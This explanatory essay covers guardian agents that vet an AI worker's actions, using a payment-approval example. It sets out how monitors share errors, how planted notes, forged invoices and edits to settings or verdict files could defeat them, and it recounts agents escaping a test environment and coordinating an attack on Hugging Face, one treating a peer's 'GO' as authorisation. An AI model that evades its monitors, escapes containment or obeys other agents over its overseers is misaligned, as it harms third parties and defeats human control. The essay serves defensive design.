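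Models show a related bias when they judge other models' work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They measured similarity by how far two models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

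This matters for auto mode and Auto-review because, in each product, the same developer makes the guardian and the worker. Exam questions differ greatly from approval decisions, but a guardian built on a closely related model may well accept the same errors that the worker accepts.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different vendor names weak evidence that two guardians are independent, because vendors train on overlapping data and may build on each other's models. It recommends measuring how correlated the guardians' errors are, and measuring again whenever either model changes. A company can do this by giving both guardians the same planted harmful payments and counting how many both miss.

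### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini's study directly measured correlated errors in payment approvals. Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved came through one of the three sources and fooled only the monitors that read that source. A forged invoice could mislead all four models that read invoices, while the monitors reading the accounting record still had the real account number.

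Three guardians that read the same invoice therefore give little more protection than one. Zanolini tested a rule that releases a payment only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted approvals was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. At 995 correct payments a day, that would mean 9 wrongly blocked instead of 74.

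The two-source rule cannot always distinguish manipulated refusals from correct ones. Suppose three guardians each read one source, and a planted note causes two of them to refuse a correct payment, so only the guardian that reads the invoice approves. On another day, an attacker forges an invoice, and again only that guardian approves. The gate receives the same verdicts both times, so no rule based only on those verdicts can release the first payment and stop the second.

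Stated generally, some safe and usable rule exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M

for every pair of attacks. A is the set of monitors that one attack fools into approving a fraud, R is the set that another attack fools into refusing a correct payment, and M is all the monitors. At least one monitor must fall outside both sets.

Zanolini's 12 monitors failed this test. One planted note made so many of them refuse that those still approving all read the same source. Adding a rule engine that compared the payment's details with the accounting record solved the problem for every attack in the study, because no wording can change the result of that comparison. Someone who forged the accounting record could still get past this check.

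The design also limits the effect of mistaken refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 30% of correct payments when their evidence seemed to show signs of tampering, and an attacker could exploit that to delay payments to honest suppliers. But only the monitors reading the suspicious source refused, so those reading two other sources could still release the payment.

These results come from synthetic payments, and Zanolini didn't preregister the tests on the largest models. Zanolini also assumes that the original request is genuine. If a fraudster tricks an employee into ordering a payment to a properly registered sham supplier, all three sources will match.

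Like fixed rules, a small monitor that tracks an agent's behaviour can usefully complement a language model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a language model judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. A monitor that didn't call a language model caught all the cases with corrupted context.

Adding checks doesn't always improve the result. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested rules, a behaviour check and a language model on 1,000 synthetic messages between agents, half of them attacks. Flagging a message whenever any of the three checks flagged it was no better overall than using the language model alone. Letting only the most precise rules act on their own matched the language model's result.

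### The policy file and the credentials

Even a guardian that works perfectly enforces whatever policy it loads, so the policy file needs at least as much protection as the guardian. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could each edit their own settings file when the user switched approval off. Gemini CLI could also edit its settings in a mode meant only to let it edit files freely. The researchers confirmed that the agents could write to the files, but not that the products then adopted the changes.

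Auto mode sends edits to Claude's own configuration to the classifier. That is better than allowing them without review, but it means the classifier reviews changes to its own rules. If an attacker gets one bad settings change past it, the classifier might enforce weaker rules on every later action. A fixed rule that denies all such edits avoids this, but the user then has to change settings by hand.

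The guardian's verdict needs protection as well. Li and colleagues found that Codex stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the worker agent can write to. They didn't show that changing the file would release a refused action, but they conclude that the reviewer is in the same trust domain as the agent it judges. A stronger gate would accept only verdicts signed with a key that the worker can't read.

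The worker may be able to read a key that isn't in its prompt. In all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process running under the same user account, and programs often keep passwords and keys there. A guardian that runs under the developer's account could therefore expose its credentials to the agent it is checking. The guardian should run under a separate account or, better, on a separate machine.

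The credentials should also allow as little as possible. The payments guardian needs to read supplier records and sign a verdict, but it doesn't need the bank password. If the gate holds that password and releases money only when the payment also passes its fixed rules, a thief with the guardian's key still has to get past the spending limits and the fraud list. A thief could do much more with the key if the guardian could also grant permissions or change accounts.

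### A security scanner that stole secrets

Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, scans software for known weaknesses. It isn't a guardian agent, but developers give it a similar position by running it automatically on their code, often where it can access passwords and keys. In March 2026 attackers used Trivy to steal these credentials.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers obtained a privileged access token in late February through a mistake in the setup of Trivy's automation. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish malicious versions. These collected secrets from the machines they ran on while still performing the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

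The team removed the malicious releases within about three hours, but the attackers got back in and published more on 22 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned customers that their passwords and keys might have leaked if they had downloaded affected copies during a window of more than three days.

A compromised guardian could do the same, giving correct verdicts on every payment while copying the supplier records elsewhere. Tests of its miss rate and false alarm rate would not reveal the copying. The company would have to limit what the guardian can read and where it can send data, and watch its network traffic for unexpected destinations.

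Aqua reports no sign of harm to its commercial products. It builds them separately, with different credentials, and does a security review before it adopts new open-source code. It advises users to refer to a version by a fingerprint of its exact contents, because the attackers had redirected existing version labels to malicious code. Users who do this miss improvements against new attacks until someone approves an update.

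### When the guardian stops working

For the same reason, security companies usually want updates to reach customers quickly. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released such an update for Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of attack. The update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and affected hospitals and airlines, among other organisations.

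CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required Falcon to compare 21 values when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's validator was meant to catch faulty updates, but it passed this one because it was also written for 21 values. Earlier tests had allowed anything in the last position, so they never exposed the fault. This is a correlated error in ordinary software, because the check relied on the same wrong assumption as the update it was checking.

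CrowdStrike's remedies included testing each update inside the program that would use it, releasing updates in stages, and giving customers more control over when they receive them. A company could likewise send 50 of its 1,000 daily payment requests to a new version of its guardian before switching the rest. If the new version refused everything, it would delay 50 payments instead of 1,000. A rise in the number of harmful payments it approved would be harder to see, because 50 requests a day would include, on average, one harmful payment every four days. The company would therefore also need to plant harmful requests in the trial.

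A guardian can also become unreachable when nothing is wrong with the update. Gosmar and Dahl warn that a guardian that every message must pass through can become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the models behind auto mode and Auto-review, including empty replies and dropped connections. In every case, both products retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action.

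Failing closed prevents unchecked actions but lets anyone who can disable the guardian stop the company's payments. A full day's requests would then need more than 33 hours of human review, and reviewers would face the same fatigue as if an attacker had flooded them with requests on purpose. Under that pressure, a manager may switch the guardian off, which would let the attacker's requests through unchecked. The company should decide beforehand what happens in an outage. For example, fixed rules could continue to release small payments to long-standing suppliers, people could review urgent payments, and everything else could wait.

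### Who checks the guardian?

The economist Leonid Hurwicz called his 2007 Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, after a line by the Roman poet Juvenal. He was writing about institutions, where rules work only if somebody enforces them and the enforcers may have their own reasons not to. Appointing a second guardian to watch the first raises the same question about the second.

A third language model would have the same difficulty, and might miss the same things as the other two. The chain of checks can end sooner if each check needs less judgement than the one before. For example, the guardian has to decide whether a payment fits the user's wishes, but a program can confirm that the guardian's policy is unchanged without having to interpret it.

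The first step is to separate access. The payments agent can propose payments but can't change the policy, the verdicts or the log. The guardian can return a verdict but can't pay anyone, and the employee who writes the policy can't approve payments. An attacker then has to compromise more than one of them to move money and hide the evidence.

Signing the policy protects the guardian's instructions from tampering. The policy's owner signs each version with a private key kept on another system, and the gate won't load a file whose signature doesn't match. If each change requires two people's signatures, a dishonest or careless employee can't weaken the rules alone. A signature proves only who approved the policy, so someone still has to test new versions.

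The log must be kept where no person or agent it records can alter it. Li and colleagues call for a log of every tool call that is stored outside the agent and is append-only, meaning that existing entries can't be changed. They also want each action linked to the input that led to it. After a fraud, an investigator could then trace a payment back to the invoice that caused it and find every other payment that the same sender influenced.

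With these in place, people can check the guardian without repeating its work. If the company plants 20 harmful requests a day and the guardian normally misses 10%, about two will get past it each day. Ten misses in a day would be a clear sign that its model, policy or software had changed, and the log would show when the misses began. The gate that checks the signatures and enforces the separation can be a small, fixed program of the kind Anderson had in mind, short enough for a person to read in full. The people who hold the signing keys are then responsible, and the company can name and replace them.

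## Weighing the protection against the worst case

Signed policies and separate accounts make a guardian agent harder to take over, but an attacker may still succeed. Before installing a guardian, a company should compare the harm it prevents in normal operation with the harm it could do if an attacker took it over.

### Two different worst cases

Suppose the payments company keeps $50 million in its main account. An attacker who controls the worker agent can propose any payment, but each must still pass the fixed rules and the guardian. An attacker who controls only the guardian can't propose payments, so the damage depends on what the guardian can do by itself. If the attacker controls both, only the fixed rules and the account balance limit the loss.

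A compromised guardian can do damage in four ways. The table compares each with having no guardian, since that is the company's alternative.

| What the guardian does | Extra cost compared with no guardian | When the company would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | None, if the other checks are still in place | Within a day or two, if someone counts refusals |
| Refuses everything | About $40,000 a day | Within hours |
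| Leaks what it reads | Depends on the records | Perhaps never |
| Uses its own access | Up to $50 million with the bank password | Probably after the money has gone |

A guardian that approves everything lets through all five harmful payments a day, which costs $10,000, the same as having no guardian. At Anthropic's March error rates, a working guardian stops about eight payments a day, so a day without refusals would be suspicious. But a careful attacker would keep the normal refusals and make an exception only for their own payments. Neither a count of refusals nor planted test payments would reveal that.

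A guardian that refuses everything delays 995 harmless payments a day, at a cost of $50 each, but also stops $10,000 of harmful ones, so the net cost is about $40,000 a day. Selective refusals are harder to notice. If the guardian refused only one supplier's invoices, the company might blame a glitch for weeks while the supplier went unpaid.

The gate applies only to payments, so it does not limit a data leak, which nobody can undo. A guardian that reads more data to judge payments can also leak more.

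A compromised guardian could empty the account without the worker agent's help if it had the bank password, but not if it had only a key for signing verdicts.

### What a refuse-only guardian adds

The safer design gives the guardian only the power to refuse. A payment must first pass the fixed rules, and the guardian can then stop it but can't release one the rules forbid. If an attacker takes over such a guardian, the added harm is mostly an outage or a leak. The two exceptions both come from decisions the company made because it trusted the guardian.

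The first is removing other checks. Suppose human reviewers used to catch four of the five harmful payments a day, and the company replaced the reviewers with the guardian. If the guardian then approves everything for 30 days before anyone notices, harmful payments cost the company $300,000. With the reviewers, it would have lost $60,000 to harmful payments and spent another $60,000 on reviews, so relying on the guardian would cost it an extra $180,000.

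The second is giving the worker agent more freedom. After a good year, the company might raise the limit on a single payment from $1,000 to $100,000. If the guardian failed to stop ten forged payments, they could then cost $1 million instead of $10,000, even though the guardian itself still can't pay anyone.

A company should therefore keep a list of the checks it dropped and the limits it raised when it installed the guardian. Without that list, it can't estimate how much damage a compromise would do.

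### The break-even rate of compromise

Three quantities decide whether the guardian is worth having on average:

- B = the harm it prevents per day
- C = the extra loss from one compromise
- q = the chance of a compromise on any given day

The guardian is worth having if B > q × C, which means

**q < B ÷ C**

Put another way, compromises must be more than C ÷ B days apart on average.

In the payments example, a guardian with a 17% miss rate stops 83% of the $10,000 in harmful payments each day, so B is $8,300 a day. If a compromise would cost the whole $50 million, the guardian prevents more loss than it causes only if compromises happen less than once in 6,024 days, or about 16 and a half years if payments go out every day. If limits cap the loss at $1 million, the guardian breaks even at one compromise in about 120 days.

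Suppose that a compromise actually happens once in five years.

| Loss from one compromise | Break-even rate | Average loss per day at once in five years | Average net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Once in 16.5 years | $27,400 | −$19,100 |
| $10 million | Once in 3.3 years | $5,500 | +$2,800 |
| $1 million | Once in 120 days | $550 | +$7,750 |

The same guardian is worth buying in the last row but not in the first. Cutting the possible loss from $50 million to $1 million has the same effect on the average as making the guardian fifty times harder to compromise, and is much easier.

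### What the calculation leaves out

The $8,300 doesn't include the guardian's costs. At the rates used earlier, wrongful refusals cost about $200 a day, and 1,000 checks at 10 cents each add $100. Subtracting these costs reduces the benefit to $8,000 and moves the break-even rate for a $50 million loss to once in about 17 years.

On the other hand, the average harmful payment of $2,000 excludes rare, very large frauds. If the guardian also stopped one $5 million fraud every ten years, its benefit would rise by nearly $1,400 a day.

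The formula also treats q as fixed. Attackers choose their targets partly by what they can steal, so a company that raises its payment limits probably increases both the loss from a compromise and the chance of one.

Some inputs are much more uncertain than others. Across the 95% interval for Anthropic's 17% miss rate (about 9% to 30%), the break-even rate for a $50 million loss ranges only from once in 15 years to once in 20. The frequency of harmful payments matters far more. If 1 payment in 20,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 200, the guardian prevents $83 in losses a day, and the break-even rate falls to about once in 1,650 years.

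The chance of a compromise is the hardest number to estimate. A record without compromises is weak evidence of a low rate, because after n years without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n per year (the upper end of a 95% interval). Three years without a compromise are therefore compatible with a rate of one a year. A company would need about 50 years without one to show that compromises happen less than once in 16.5 years.

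A supplier with 500 customers collects 50 years of combined experience in just over a month. But those customers aren't independent if they all run the same software, because one malicious update could reach all 500 on the same day. If the loss is capped at $1 million, a single company needs only about one clean year, so the cap also makes the decision easier to check against experience.

### When averages are the wrong guide

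Average savings matter less to a company that a single compromise could bankrupt. Suppose a company has $20 million in reserves, and a compromise would cost $50 million and happen once in 50 years. The average loss is about $2,700 a day, well below the $8,300 that the guardian prevents. Yet the company would have an 18% chance of going bankrupt within ten years, and if it did, it would not receive the savings it expected in later years.

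Bankruptcy also distorts the company's calculation. It can lose only the $20 million it has, so the other $30 million of the loss falls on its suppliers, lenders and customers. If it counts only its own loss, it will accept one compromise every 6.6 years instead of one every 16.5.

Liability for an agent's mistakes is still unsettled. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying. Six large banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September 2026 of an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" in purchases by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). For now the loss may fall on the customer. Aaron Painter, head of the company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who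 Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks hold customers responsible for a purchase once they have authorised an AI to act. A developer that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to make the guardian hard to compromise.

### Expected loss or the worst case?

The best argument for using expected loss is that every option has a worst case, including having no guardian, which leaves a hijacked worker agent with one fewer check to get past. A company that looked only at worst cases would treat a once-in-ten-years risk the same as a once-in-10,000-years risk. It would also have no reason to stop adding reviewers and delays until they halted its payments.

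The best argument for planning around the worst case is that it doesn't depend on how often attackers compromise guardians, which nobody knows. An estimate of that rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and attackers are trying to make it wrong. A cap of $1 million holds however often they succeed.

The two methods work best in sequence. The company should first cap the loss at an amount it could survive and that wouldn't fall mainly on others. It can then use averages to decide whether the guardian is worth having and which possible cap is cheapest. Using averages alone is reasonable only if the worst case is already small.

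OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports that order. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding didn't include hundreds of its agents working together.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

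METR, which tests AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

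That figure affects any estimate of the blast radius. A company with 20 payments agents might limit each to $5,000 a day and assume that only one will go wrong at a time. If they all fail together, the daily loss could reach $100,000, or $3.5 million with 700 agents. Limits therefore need to cover the agents' combined payments.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. The damage could have been much worse, but part of it fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

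OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated, noting in its reasoning that its task didn't cover harming an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without them. An approval gate is useful only if it checks who gave the approval and whether they had the authority to give it.

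No guardian was running during this incident, so none was compromised. OpenAI hadn't applied its reviewer model, Auto-review, or its monitors of agents' reasoning to these tests. It later ran Auto-review on records of the incident and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests after the incident, and its investigators had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitors.

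Wijk and colleagues had less encouraging results when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand long records. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but a guardian that adopted an agent's point of view could excuse harmful actions without any attacker's help.

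A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the same type of test. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The attack had ended without OpenAI's intervention. Many of the agents' runs had stopped around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face had cut off access the next day.

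The shutdown was also slow. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the message board's average rate, the agents would exchange more than 250 messages and files in that time, which helps explain why OpenAI's goal is a fully automatic shutdown.

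A lawsuit California filed in November 2026 alleges that the problem persisted. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

### Measures that cap the loss

The ranking below starts with measures that work even if every model has failed and nobody has noticed. Those further down need someone to notice the attack, judge it correctly or act quickly. The amounts are invented.

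| Rank | Measure | In the payments example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow access | The agents can reach an account holding $600,000, not $50 million | Nobody widens the access |
| 2 | Spending limits | All agents together can pay out $400,000 a day | The bank or the gate enforces the limit |
| 3 | Delayed execution | First payments to new suppliers wait 24 hours | Someone notices in time |
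| 4 | Reversible steps | Agents archive supplier records instead of deleting them | Someone notices, and the undo works |
| 5 | Two independent approvals | Two people approve any payment above $50,000 | The approvers don't make the same mistake |
| 6 | Shutdown that reaches sub-agents | One command withdraws every agent's keys | Someone notices, decides and reaches every agent |

Narrow access comes first because an attacker can't spend money that the agents can't reach. The company normally pays out $300,000 a day, so a separate system could add that amount to the agents' account each morning. If an attacker emptied the account and one more top-up went in before anyone noticed, the loss would be $900,000, within the $1 million cap. Kiplinger similarly advises consumers to give the AI read-only access to their main account and a separate account with a limited balance to spend. Narrow access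 is also the only measure in the table that greatly reduces the risk of leaks, since a guardian can't leak records it has never been able to read.

A daily spending limit caps each day's loss but not the total. At $400,000 a day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for a week could take $2.8 million if the account held enough. The system that carries out the action also has to enforce the limit. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne whose AI assistant tried to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The booking system didn't check whether he was allowed to cancel other people's places, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then couldn't undo it.

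Delaying execution is cheap when it covers only a few payments. If 20 payments a day go to new suppliers and each delay costs 50 cents, the total is $10 a day. But the delay has to be longer than the company takes to notice an attack and stop it. OpenAI took eight days to detect suspicious activity after the attack on Hugging Face began, and a 24-hour delay would not help a company that takes that long. Something outside the guardian also has to check the payment during the delay, such as an employee who phones the supplier.

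Reversible steps work very well for records and code. They rank below delay because the largest losses here come from payments and leaks, which are the hardest to reverse.

Requiring two approvals still depends on judgement, and both approvers may miss the same bad payments. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies whose agents start payments to re-examine approval thresholds and the separation of duties, because controls built around a person clicking "approve" may need redesigning. Two approvers are best used to guard the first two measures, because anyone who can raise the spending limit or widen an agent's access without a second approver can remove the cap on the loss.

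Shutdown ranks last because it can't recover what has already gone, but a company needs it to end an incident. Withdrawing the keys that agents use is easier than finding every agent and subagent, because it also cuts off access for any the company has overlooked. However, shutdown only reaches the company's own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organisation's control from those that meet other organisations' agents under shared rules or on the open internet. If the payments agent has already placed an order with a supplier's agent, stopping the payments agent doesn't cancel the order.

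A company can practise the shutdown on a quiet day, time it, and check for anything still running afterwards. If detection usually takes four hours and shutdown takes two, a 24-hour delay on new suppliers leaves a reasonable margin, while a five-hour delay would be too short.
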